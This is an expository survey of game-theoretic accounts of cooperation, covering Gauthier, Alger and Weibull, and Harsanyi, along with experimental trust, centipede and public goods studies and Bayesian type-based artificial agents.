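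One such problem is disagreement about probabilities. To see why it matters, take two people who dispute a field worth 100, which they could fight over at a cost of 10 each. If both think the fight would be even, each expects 40 from it, and both would prefer to divide the field equally. But if each is 70% sure of winning, each expects 60 from fighting. No division can give both of them 60, so they fight. Neither has to be greedy or mistaken about justice. (The disagreement could not be common knowledge between people with a common prior.)

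The other problem is doubt about whether people are morally motivated to enforce the law. Suppose a thief gains 10 if nobody intervenes and loses 20 if somebody does. He steals if he thinks the chance of intervention is below one-third. All his neighbours may be ready to defend the victim, but this deters him only if he believes it. If he doesn't, he steals, and the neighbours enforce the law afterwards, with fighting that could have been avoided if he had known they were ready.

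Chung concludes that these problems justify only an "ultra-ultra-minimal state", which does nothing except solve them. Such a state might publish an impartial estimate of who would win a fight, or make people's willingness to enforce the law publicly known. This information would be enough to deter a thief whose neighbours would intervene, but it would encourage one whose neighbours were too frightened or indifferent to do so. The argument for so small a state therefore depends on most people having the motives that Locke attributed to them.

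### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier wanted to show that people can cooperate rationally without a government to punish them and without a guilty conscience. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he distinguishes two ways of choosing. A "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever has the highest expected payoff. A "constrained maximiser" does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

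A constrained maximiser has the standard payoffs and would get 3 by betraying a cooperator, but she follows a rule against doing so. Guilt, by contrast, changes the conscientious type's payoffs.

If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers get 2 each and any other pair gets 1 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a constrained maximiser then does at least as well as a straightforward one whoever she meets, and sometimes better. But real people can only guess at one another's dispositions. Gauthier called people "translucent" rather than transparent or opaque.

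To find out when constrained maximisation does better than straightforward maximisation among translucent people, let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *a*. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, with probability *b* she mistakes him for another constrained maximiser and he exploits her. In all other cases both players defect and get 1.

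- A constrained maximiser gains 1 from mutual recognition and loses 1 when someone exploits her, so she expects 1 + *ra* − (1 − *r*)*b*.
- A straightforward maximiser gains 2 each time he exploits someone, so he expects 1 + 2*rb*.

Constrained maximisation therefore pays better when *ra* > (1 + *r*)*b*, or

*a*/*b* > 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Recognition must be more likely than exploitation by a factor of |
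|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

If constrained maximisers recognise each other 70% of the time and mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own 20% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 3.5, and they do better than straightforward maximisers only if they make up more than 40% of the population. Below that share, a self-interested person should choose to be a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier's argument can therefore show why a cooperative society would last, but not how one could grow from a few cooperative people among many selfish ones.

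The chances of recognition and exploitation also depend on how hard people try to deceive others and to detect deception. An impostor who passes as a constrained maximiser gains 2 on meeting a real one, whereas a real one gains only 1 from being recognised. Impostors therefore have more reason to work on how they appear to others. Gauthier replied that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at detecting impostors. That is true, but it doesn't tell us which side will succeed. Some critics doubt that people can reliably recognise each other's dispositions.

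Derek Parfit and others raised a different objection, which applies even if recognition is perfect. Suppose Claudia has recognised Laura as a constrained maximiser and has already performed. Laura can now get 3 by defecting, and Claudia can no longer respond. It was in Laura's interest to *have* a cooperative disposition, but it is unclear why she should still act on it. If a tyrant with a mind-reading machine spared only those who were disposed to burn down their own houses, it would be rational to acquire that disposition. It would not follow that it was rational to burn down the house once the tyrant had left.

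Gauthier answered that we should judge dispositions first. If a disposition is the best one to have, the acts that express it are rational, even those that leave the person worse off at the time. This will satisfy someone who already thinks of rationality this way, but the Foole doesn't, and he can ask why he should judge today's act by yesterday's reasons. Laura would do better still if she could drop her disposition at the last moment without Claudia noticing in advance. Gauthier's argument seems to work only if people's dispositions are hard to fake and hard to drop, and such dispositions are much like a conscience.

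### Alger and Weibull on hidden moral preferences

Cooperation can survive even if cooperative people can't recognise each other, as long as they meet often enough. In *Homo Moralis*, the economists Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences would survive in the long run if people couldn't see each other's preferences but tended to meet others who shared their own. In their model, people choose according to their preferences, and biological or cultural evolution favours the preferences that bring the highest material payoffs.

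The preferences that stand out are a mixture of selfishness and a Kantian concern with what would happen if everyone did the same. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff from doing *x* when the other player does *y*. A person of the type Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* maximises

(1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*),

where *k*, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person is selfish. At 1 she considers only what would happen if both players acted as she does, like Istrate's agent.

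With the standard payoffs, suppose she thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*. Then

- cooperating is worth (1 − *k*) × 2*p* + 2*k*
- defecting is worth (1 − *k*) × (2*p* + 1) + *k*

The difference between them is 2*k* − 1, which doesn't depend on her belief *p*, so she cooperates if *k* is at least one-half (at exactly one-half she is indifferent). A conscientious soldier with a guilt cost of 1.5 needs to be two-thirds sure that his comrade will stay before he stays at his own mortar, but a *homo moralis* soldier with a *k* of 0.6 stays whatever he expects his comrade to do.

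Other payoffs can lead to partial cooperation. In an earlier version of the article, Alger and Weibull (2012) consider a prisoner's dilemma in which players get 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Players defect if *k* is at most one-quarter and cooperate if it is at least two-thirds. Between those values they randomise, and when *k* is one-half they cooperate two-thirds of the time.

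Evolution determines *k* through the "index of assortativity", σ. The index is defined for a population in which almost everyone (the residents) has the same preferences and a few newcomers have different ones. It is the chance that a resident meets a resident minus the chance that a newcomer meets a resident, when newcomers are extremely rare. Since residents nearly always meet each other, σ is in effect the chance that a newcomer meets another newcomer. If people meet at random, σ is 0.

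Alger and Weibull proved that when preferences are hidden, *homo moralis* with *k* equal to σ is stable against any rare newcomers who would behave differently. They also proved that other preferences are unstable if they lead residents to a single way of behaving that *homo moralis* with this *k* would not adopt among its own kind.

The standard payoffs show why. If a few defectors enter a population of cooperators, each meets another defector with probability σ and gets 1, and otherwise meets a cooperator and gets 3. Her average payoff is 3 − 2σ, while the residents get 2. *Homo moralis* with *k* = σ places the same value, 3 − 2σ, on defecting against a cooperator. So when residents with these preferences choose the act they value most, they in effect choose one that leaves a newcomer nothing to gain by acting differently.

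Siblings are a simple example. If a child has a rare trait, it almost certainly came from one parent, and a sibling has an even chance of inheriting it from the same parent. So σ is one-half, the value at which cooperation becomes worthwhile with the standard payoffs. If each child has a 20% chance of getting its values from a random adult in the wider society, σ falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.32, and the stable type defects.

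The theorem covers only interactions between two people in symmetrical positions, and its stability result requires *homo moralis* to have a single best reply to the behaviour it would settle into. It also assumes that preferences stay hidden. When people can see each other's preferences, other motives may do better because they influence how others behave, just as Claudia, though selfish, performed because she knew Laura had a conscience.

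A more important limit for ethics is that evolution in the model selects for behaviour, not reasons. When σ is above one-half, a person who cooperates out of habit or fear of hell does just as well in the prisoner's dilemma as one who asks what would happen if everyone defected. Alger and Weibull point out that no type can be stable against newcomers who behave identically. *Homo moralis* has the advantage that one formula gives the right behaviour in many different games, whereas a habit of cooperating might be disastrous in some.

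The theorem also takes the matching process as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) examines what happens when people choose their partners. Preferences for efficient outcomes can then spread because people who share them can pair up. But if preferences are hidden, only those combined with "parochialism", a strong form of favouritism towards one's own kind, can prevail. Even with fixed matching, the stable *k* is high among relatives and neighbours and close to zero among strangers who meet at random. This could help explain why people often treat insiders better than outsiders, but it does not justify it.

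More morality does not always lead to better results. In *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, Alger and Weibull (2017) compare *homo moralis* with altruists, who put some weight on the other person's payoff. Both motives improve outcomes in standard public goods games. In coordination games, morality can remove an inefficient equilibrium that altruism cannot. In the stag hunt, for example, a *homo moralis* who expects the other hunter to go for hares will still hunt the stag if *k*, the weight she puts on what would happen if both did the same, is above one-third. An altruist with the same expectation will go for a hare unless she cares about the other's payoff at least as much as her own.

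In infinitely repeated games, however, either motive can make cooperation harder to sustain. One reason is that a player may be unwilling to punish defection. With the standard payoffs, a player whose *k* is above one-half prefers to cooperate in each round, even with someone who has always defected. If she always acts on that preference, a selfish partner can exploit her indefinitely without fear of retaliation.

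### Harsanyi's case for rules

Istrate reports a common objection to Kantian reasoning in games. The political theorist Jon Elster called such reasoning a form of "magical thinking", because people who reason this way act as if their own choice could make others choose the same. The reasoning can also fail when two acts would be equally good if everyone did them. Two drivers who each ask what would happen if everyone did the same may still choose different sides of the road. Alger and Weibull's theorem partly answers Elster's objection, since their agents do well because they meet others like themselves, not because their choices influence anyone. Harsanyi tried a different answer, which starts from the good of everyone.

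Harsanyi was a utilitarian, but in several papers from 1977 onwards he argued that the usual form of utilitarianism has a problem with large groups. In game-theoretic terms, an *act* utilitarian treats everyone else's strategy as fixed, including the strategies of other act utilitarians, and does whatever then has the best consequences for everyone. A *rule* utilitarian treats only the strategies of non-utilitarians as fixed, and follows the rule, or strategy, that would have the best consequences if all rule utilitarians followed it.

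In Harsanyi's voting example, a very desirable measure will pass only if all of its supporters vote, and they cannot communicate. Suppose there are 1,000 supporters, each of whom gains 10 units of utility if the measure passes and loses 1 unit through the slight inconvenience of voting. For an act utilitarian, voting is worthwhile if the chance that all 999 others will vote is at least one in 10,000. If she treats their choices as independent, she has to be about 99.1% sure that each of them will vote. If she is only 99% sure, she stays at home, and so do others who reason as she does. They are in a 1,000-player stag hunt, even though none of them is selfish. Rule utilitarians all vote, because they compare a total net gain of 9,000 units if everyone votes with nothing if nobody does.

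Harsanyi's rule utilitarians also do better than act utilitarians when some people's motives are hidden. Suppose each supporter has a 99.5% chance of being a utilitarian, and the rest never vote. The chance that all 1,000 are utilitarians is only about 0.7%. A rule of voting would then cost 995 on average and bring an expected benefit of about 67, so rule utilitarians stay at home. But act utilitarians who expect each other to vote will all vote, because each compares only her own cost of 1 with the expected benefit of 67. Act utilitarians can therefore err in either direction, staying at home when they should all vote or all voting when they should stay at home.

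If 800 of 1,000 votes were enough, and all the supporters were utilitarians, the best common rule would be for each to vote with about 84% probability. This rule is a version of the improved "What if everyone did that?" test for the volunteer's dilemma. It lets some people stay at home but leaves almost no risk that the measure fails.

Harsanyi thought rules had a further advantage for promises and rights. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it would do slightly more good, after counting the disappointment and any loss of trust. Suppose the friend who promised to help with a move on Saturday finds that another family needs him a little more. If he is known to be an act utilitarian, nobody can safely rely on his promises when making plans. Rule utilitarians also consider how a rule affects what people expect of each other, so they would choose a rule that allows fewer exceptions.

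The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. Harsanyi could reply that a rule with an exception for every such case would no longer give anyone the assurance that makes promises useful. This holds even for secret breaches, because people would trust promises less if they knew that the accepted rule allowed breaking them when nobody would find out.

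That is a good argument for wanting a society of rule utilitarians, but it gives a single person less reason to be one. In the voting example, voting is also the best act for anyone who expects the others to vote, so utilitarians need only a way to coordinate. With promises, however, people's trust depends on how many rule utilitarians they think there are, and one person's secret decision to break a promise does not noticeably change that number. A rule utilitarian who keeps the promise therefore gives up a greater good that she could have brought about unnoticed. To explain why she should keep it, Harsanyi has to rely on her commitment to a common strategy, and anyone who doubted that Laura should keep to her disposition after Claudia had performed can raise the same doubt here.

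## Experiments with people

Harsanyi's defence of promises relies on people who keep a commitment even when nobody would notice a breach. Experiments give some idea of how many such people there are. Experimenters usually pay players according to their choices and keep them anonymous, so someone who gives money away can't expect a reward for it later. Weibull's distinction between protocols and games implies that people who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played for money have not refuted game theory. Alfano, Rusch and Uhl (2018), in *Ethics, Morality, and Game Theory*, conclude that such people "care about something in addition to their own monetary payoffs", but it is harder to find out what else they care about.

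### Trust between strangers

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the standard trust game in 1995. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, 32 pairs took part and every player started with $10. As in the version described earlier, the experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. Each pair played once, in complete anonymity.

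Thirty of the 32 investors sent money, and five sent everything. On average they sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, so they lost 50 cents by trusting. But the trustees differed widely. Of the 28 whose investors had sent more than $1, 12 returned at most $1, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent.

Berg and colleagues then gave 28 new pairs a summary of what the first 32 had done. The summary showed that many trustees had kept nearly everything, but the new investors still sent slightly more than the first group had, $5.36 on average, and got back $6.46. The increase in returns was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that knowing about other people's trust makes trustees more generous.

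Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications of the game with more than 23,000 participants. They found that the amount people send depends on whether payment is random and whether the partner is simulated. The amount trustees return depends partly on whether they are students and whether everyone plays both roles.

*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) used representative samples from six rich countries, 7,236 people in all, rather than students. Both players started with 10 units of currency (in the United States, $10). Investors sent 60% of theirs, and trustees returned 34% of what they had, compared with 50% and 37% in an earlier meta-analysis. The 34% is more generous than it looks because what trustees had included their own starting money. If an investor sends 6 units, which are tripled to 18, the trustee has 28 in total and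 returns about 9.5, so the investor makes a profit. However, everyone played both roles and only one of several tasks counted for payment, and Johnson and Mislin's results suggest that such details matter.

Sending money is also an ambiguous sign of trust. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that investors have lost money on average in many of these experiments. If they sent money only for the return, they would be repeating a bad investment. Kovacs and colleagues also had their participants divide 10 units with someone who had no say in the split. The amount people gave in that task predicted what they sent in the trust game better than their expectations of a return did, though it accounted for only 13% of the variation.

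In 2004 James Cox tried to separate trust and reciprocity from generosity by changing one feature of the trust game at a time. In one variant the trustee could not return anything, so investors could send money only out of generosity. In another the trustee received the money automatically, so returning some could not be a response to the investor's trust. Investors sent less in the first variant than in the original game, and trustees returned less in the second, which suggests that both trust and reciprocity play a part.

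Later experiments have replicated only half of this result. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment online with a non-student sample of Americans. Investors again sent less when they could get nothing back, but trustees did not return significantly less when the money had come to them automatically. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, had already found the same two results with workers from an online job site.

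These replications raise a doubt about whether trustees have the kind of conscience Laura had in the worked examples. She felt guilty only about betraying Claudia after Claudia had performed. Trustees who return just as much to someone who took no risk seem to have a more general wish to share. Either motive makes trust worthwhile in the ordinary game, but if Laura had only a general wish to share, she would not feel that she owed Claudia anything extra for having gone first.

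### Seeing what the other player did

In theory, taking turns should greatly increase cooperation among people who can't see each other's consciences. In the earlier population, with guilt costs distributed evenly from 0 to 3, distrust spreads until nobody cooperates when both players choose at once. If one player moves first, the two-thirds of second movers with a guilt cost above 1 will respond to cooperation by cooperating. Even a selfish first mover then expects 4/3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so every first mover should cooperate.

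Dijkstra and van Assen (2016) analyse a model of this kind in *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game*. Each player privately puts some value on mutual cooperation beyond the money it brings. This value varies continuously from person to person and is negative for people who dislike cooperating. They use the model to explain existing results and do not report a new experiment. They cite three studies that found more cooperation when players took turns, and one by Friedel Bolle and Peter Ockenfels (1990), who expected the same difference but did not find it.

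Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton (2001) studied one-off dilemmas in which players took turns. Reciprocity explained their results well, but altruism did not. Second movers reciprocated cooperation less often as doing so became more expensive. Guilt that does not grow with the gain from betrayal would have this effect, because a larger gain outweighs it in more people. These results fit poorly with the two online replications of Cox's experiment, in which trustees shared about as much whether or not anyone had trusted them. The games and the subjects differ, so reciprocity may matter more in some settings than in others.

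Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger tried to measure Kantian and social motives together. Their subjects played sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, in which one person proposes a division and the other can reject it. Subjects chose for both roles and reported what they expected others to do. These expectations help to separate the motives, because a person who cares about her partner's payoff has to consider what the partner will probably do, whereas the Kantian part of *homo moralis* depends on what would happen if both followed the same strategy.

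Van Leeuwen and Alger found that two types describe their subjects fairly well. One combines Kantian morality with a dislike of inequality, and the other combines it with spite. This finding can be reconciled with Alger and Weibull's theorem, in which strangers who meet at random have a degree of morality of zero, because the theorem describes which preferences survive in the long run, and people bring to the laboratory preferences they formed among relatives and neighbours. The estimates also depend on which motives the statistical model includes, so cooperation out of habit could be mistaken for a Kantian concern.

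### Passing a growing pile of money

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had college students play in seven sessions of 18 or 20 people. In the basic game, the first player could take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other, or pass. Each pass doubled both amounts and gave the other player the same choice. If the players passed all four times, the first got $6.40 and the second $1.60.

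Backward induction implies that the first player should take the 40 cents immediately. EconPort reports that first players did so in 7% of four-decision games and 1% of six-decision games. When McKelvey and Palfrey quadrupled the stakes in the four-decision game, the figure was 15%.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained the passing by supposing that a few players are altruists who always pass. For a selfish player, passing halves her payoff if the other player then takes, and quadruples it if the other passes and she takes on her next turn. She should therefore pass if the other player has at least a one-in-seven chance of passing too. She can also gain by imitating an altruist, as a selfish Laura gained by imitating a conscientious one.

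McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that about 5% of players were altruists. We can work out the equilibrium with this share as we did for Claudia and Laura. The table compares that equilibrium with how often players took the money at each decision, counting only games that reached that decision.

| Decision | Taker gets | Other gets | Chance of taking, in equilibrium with 5% altruists | Chance of taking, in the experiment |
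|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 0% | 7% |
| 2 | $0.80 | $0.20 | 65% | 38% |
| 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 86% | 65% |
| 4 | $3.20 | $0.80 | 86% | 75% |

The simple model correctly predicts that players become more likely to take as the pile grows, but it makes the change too abrupt. McKelvey and Palfrey's full model fits better because its players also make mistakes and can be wrong about how common altruists are. But because this model can explain a surprising pass in three ways, it is harder to tell how much of the passing comes from altruists and their imitators. The 5% estimate also comes from one mixture of students. Engineering & Science (1994), Caltech's magazine, reports that the Caltech students took so quickly that hardly any of their games reached the later decisions.

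A second experiment suggests that mistakes are important. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) kept the total amount of money fixed, so players could not gain jointly by passing. Taking at once was both the equilibrium and the fair outcome. People still often passed instead, which a small number of altruists can't easily explain.

Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, varied how the game ends. The pile grew by equal steps over six decisions. If everyone passed, the players would get nothing in one version (164 participants) and split the pile equally in the other (162 participants). Selfish players should take at once in both versions.

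Most games with the worthless ending stopped at the second or third decision. With the fair ending, many games stopped at the first decision and many others reached the equal split. The fair ending raised the estimated chance of reaching the end by 24 percentage points. When participants played a second time, the share of fair-ending games that stopped at the first decision fell from 30% to 15%.

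Saponara and colleagues then fitted a model in which players care about their partner's money. The best-fitting weight on the partner's payoff was 0.1 with the worthless ending and 0.4 with the fair one. The weight probably also reflects something other than altruism, such as a belief that others would hold out for an equal split, since it seems unlikely that a different ending made people four times as altruistic. In a separate test, people who passed tended to be more prosocial, but with the fair ending more of those who passed were individualists, who care mainly about their own earnings.

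### Giving and punishing in groups

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) used the public goods game described earlier, with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Their 112 subjects in Zurich played ten rounds in which they could pay to reduce each other's earnings and ten in which they could not. Some stayed in one group throughout, and others joined a new group every round. The table shows the average share of their tokens that subjects contributed.

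| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 38% | 85% |
| New group every round | 19% | 58% |

Selfish players would contribute nothing in any of these conditions, because everyone knew which round was last. When groups changed, a free rider who reformed after a fine would benefit some other group, so the person who paid to impose the fine got almost nothing back, but people still paid. They may have been angry, or cared about fairness, or carried over a habit from ordinary life, where they do meet the same people again. We can't tell which from the contributions alone. Contributions also overstate the benefit to the group, because every fine costs money for both the person who imposes it and the person who receives it.

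People sometimes punish those who cooperate, too. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. A player could spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. In some cities nearly all the punishment was aimed at people who had given less than the punisher, but in others, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished those who had given as much or more. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 of the 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

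Some of this may be revenge by free riders against the people they suspect of having fined them. Herrmann and colleagues found more of it where civic norms and the rule of law were weak. Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies and found that punishment raises cooperation more in societies where people trust each other more. These comparisons can't show which causes which, but they make it risky to conclude from experiments in Zurich that groups will enforce good norms if we let them punish.

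Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked how people respond to others' giving when nobody can punish. Their 44 subjects filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. The table determined the real contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% gave more as others gave more up to a point, and then gave less as others gave still more.

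This mixture can explain why contributions decline even if no one becomes more selfish. Suppose half of a large population gives exactly the previous round's average and the other half gives nothing. The average then halves every round, from 10 tokens to 5 to 2.5. The actual conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the others' average, which would speed up the decline. Punishment can stop the decline by making free riders give, which raises the average that conditional cooperators match.

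The experiment shows that many people's generosity depends on what others do, even when the game is played only once and they have no reputation to protect. But forty-four students are too few to estimate shares precisely, and a table of intentions is not the same as behaviour over many rounds.

### Testing the reputation model

In the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, selfish people cooperate until near the end of a long game because each might be facing someone who plays tit-for-tat. Andreoni and Miller tested this in their 1993 paper *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Players got 7 each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the cooperator got nothing. One group of 14 people played twenty ten-round games, with a new partner for each game. Another group of 14 played 200 rounds and changed partners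 after every round, so they could not build reputations.

People in the ten-round games cooperated more, mostly in the early rounds, as the model implies. Andreoni and Miller also manipulated beliefs by telling a third group that each partner had an even chance of being a computer that played tit-for-tat, which raised cooperation further.

But the people who could not build reputations also kept cooperating at a steady rate, even after 200 rounds with changing partners. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people really are altruistic, and that the reputations in the other group were "well-deserved". This supports the model's assumption that some players have unusual motives, and means that some of the cooperation in the ten-round games was not imitation.

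Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared single and repeated dilemmas and concluded that neither altruism nor reputation alone could explain behaviour in both. Only about a quarter of their subjects individually behaved as the reputation model requires. Averages can hide this, because if some people stop cooperating in round three, others in round six and others never, the group's average cooperation declines gradually even though no individual's does.

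In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens separated the two motives by letting second movers make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Someone who repays cooperation only when more rounds will follow is protecting a reputation. Between one-third and two-thirds of the second movers who cooperated followed this pattern, and the rest repaid cooperation even in the last round.

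Another experiment, at Ohio State University, removed the uncertainty that the reputation model needs. The 264 students played ten-round games in pairs, with one player moving first, using Andreoni and Miller's payoffs. They earned about $27 on average. After five games they played five more against new partners. In one version, first movers could then see everything their partner had done in the first five games. The second movers had not known that anyone would see this record. Those who had betrayed people near the end of a game could no longer pass for players who always reciprocate, so the model implies that first movers should defect against them from the start.

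Cooperation was slightly higher when first movers could see the second movers' records than when the records stayed hidden. Among first movers who had usually opened by defecting, 73% became mostly trusting when they could see the records, compared with 32% when they could not. Of the second movers whose visible records showed them to be imitators or defectors, 55% mainly cooperated in the later games and 26% mainly defected.

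A defender of the reputation model could reply that one betrayal does not prove that a person is selfish. The person might have a conscience that sometimes fails, and even a small chance of this can support cooperation over ten rounds. That is possible, but the reply makes the model very hard to test, because hardly any record of play could then rule out such a conscience.

### One pattern, several explanations

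Cooperation that lasts for a while and collapses near the end fits the reputation model, but it also fits players who have never thought about reputation. Suppose a first mover in the Ohio State game believes that her partner is equally likely to stop cooperating in any of the ten rounds, or not to stop at all. If he is still cooperating when they reach the last round, he will either stop then or not stop at all, so she thinks there is an even chance that he will repay her. Cooperating brings her 7 if he repays it and defecting brings a certain 4, so she needs a chance of at least 4/7 and therefore defects. She cooperates in the first nine rounds because the odds are better and she has future gains to protect.

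The player needs no theory of why her partner cooperates and does not consider what he believes about her. She would trust him more if she saw that he had cooperated with other people for eight rounds, even if he then betrayed them. In the reputation model, the same record proves that he is selfish.

John Kagel and Peter McGee (2014) studied people's reasoning more directly by having teams of two play repeated dilemmas and recording the messages between teammates. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier. They did not discuss pretending to be an unusual type and did not seem to consider that the other team might be making the same calculation.

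Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had people play twenty-five games of ten rounds each, and found that cooperation ended earlier as players gained experience. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed earlier experiments and ran new ones with games of four or eight rounds. They found that people learn to use threshold strategies, cooperating conditionally up to a certain round and defecting from then on. With experience, the threshold moves towards the start of the game, but often very slowly. Players seem to learn backward induction one round at a time, rather than reasoning from the last round to the first all at once, and many experiments end long before they could finish learning it.

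So a model with hidden types may describe what people do without describing how they decide. This matters much more for predicting behaviour under different conditions than for summarising it, because imitators should stop cooperating when others can tell they are imitating, while people who follow a threshold may continue.

A model of types is more convincing if it correctly predicts data that the modeller did not use to build it. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt (1988) came close to this. In their repeated investment game, they gave a few second movers payoffs that made cooperating more profitable than defecting. The results fitted a reputation equilibrium if first movers believed that another 17% of second movers would cooperate even though they would earn more by defecting. Camerer and Weigelt then ran new sessions in which every second mover would earn more by defecting, and the results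 were surprisingly close to what the 17% implied.

John Neral and Jack Ochs (1992) repeated this kind of experiment and then changed the payoffs. The equilibrium had described how people played the original game, but they responded to the change in the opposite direction to the one the theory implies. Adding a private belief like the 17% did not correct the prediction.

There is little evidence that people cooperate because they haven't thought the game through. Saponara and colleagues found that participants' scores on questions with tempting wrong answers did not predict how they played the centipede game. In another experiment, a questionnaire that prompted investors to think strategically before the trust game did not reduce the amount they sent. People can evidently reflect on these games and still choose to take the risk of cooperating.

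### Cursed equilibrium

In a Bayesian equilibrium, everyone understands how other players' acts depend on their private information. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005 that people underestimate this dependence. In their *cursed equilibrium*, players correctly predict how often others will choose each act, but partly ignore which types choose it.

Let σ(*a* | *t*) be the probability that a person of type *t* chooses act *a*, and let σ̄(*a*) be the average of this probability over all types. A player whose degree of cursedness is χ behaves as if type *t* chose *a* with probability

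(1 − χ) × σ(*a* | *t*) + χ × σ̄(*a*).

If χ is 0, this is the ordinary Bayesian equilibrium. If χ is 1, a player thinks that every type behaves the same way, so she learns nothing about people's types from what they do.

Suppose half the strangers in a railway station are honest and half are thieves. Thieves always offer to watch a traveller's suitcase, but only one honest person in five does. The traveller gains 10 by leaving the suitcase with an honest person and loses 5 by leaving it with a thief. One offer in six comes from an honest person, so a traveller who accepts an offer loses 2.5 on average.

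A fully cursed traveller knows that 60% of strangers make offers and that half of all strangers are honest, but he doesn't ask why this stranger is offering. So he thinks there is an even chance that the stranger is honest, expects to gain 2.5, and hands over the suitcase. A partly cursed traveller puts the chance between one-sixth and one-half, and accepts if χ is above one-half.

Eyster and Rabin found that a model with some degree of cursedness fitted the results of a range of experiments better than a model with none. The best-known case is the winner's curse in auctions for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field. The highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most. People overpay because they fail to consider that if they win, everyone else bid less, which suggests their own estimate was too high.

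Cursedness makes no difference to the two soldiers who choose at the same time. Each soldier's payoff depends on whether his comrade stays, but not on the comrade's reasons, so he only needs to know the average probability that his comrade stays. The mistake matters when the other person's type affects the outcome directly, as with the suitcase, or when a player has to learn about someone from their actions.

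Fong and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to sequential games, and *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) applies this version, among other theories, to centipede experiments. A cursed player moves only part of the way from her old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives, so it is harder to build a good reputation with her. Suppose Laura performs, and Claudia's belief that Laura is conscientious should rise from 25% to 50%. If χ is one-half, it rises only to 37.5%, which is too low for Claudia to perform in the last round.

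A bad reputation is also harder to acquire. If Claudia starts with a 10% belief that Laura is conscientious and sees her betray someone in a way that no conscientious person would, that belief should fall to zero, but with the same degree of cursedness it falls only to 5%. This may be one reason first movers at Ohio State kept trusting partners whose records showed them to be selfish.

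## Formal models of artificial agents with private information

The subjects in these experiments often learned less from one another's conduct than Bayes' rule implies, but someone who builds an artificial agent can write the rule into its program. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys groups of interacting language models (the programs behind chatbots) and likens an agent's private information to a player's type in Harsanyi's sense. Researchers have used types to help an agent work with strangers, serve a person, bargain, and learn as it plays.

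### Working with an unknown partner

Suppose an agent must work with a partner it has never met, and the two have had no chance to agree on anything. In 2013 Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy proposed a method for this called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse when it works. A type here is a complete rule of behaviour, which takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next act. The agent proceeds as follows:

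1. It starts with a list of types and a probability for each.
2. When the partner acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. It looks ahead through the possible futures, weights them by these probabilities, and chooses the act with the highest expected total payoff.

The agent predicts its partner's behavior and acts on that prediction, much as Kadane and Larkey recommended. It doesn't assume that its partner reasons the same way or shares its prior, and it doesn't need the two players' strategies to form a Bayesian equilibrium.

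An agent that looks ahead also considers what its actions would reveal. Suppose ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma remain, with the standard payoffs, and the partner either always cooperates or retaliates permanently after a defection. The agent can't find out which by cooperating. If it defects from now on, it gets 30 from an unconditional cooperator and 12 from a retaliator. If it cooperates until the last round and then defects, it gets 21 from either. It should therefore defect at once if it thinks the partner is more likely than not to be an unconditional cooperator. Unless the designer includes something like guilt in its payoffs, the agent will exploit anyone it expects not to retaliate.

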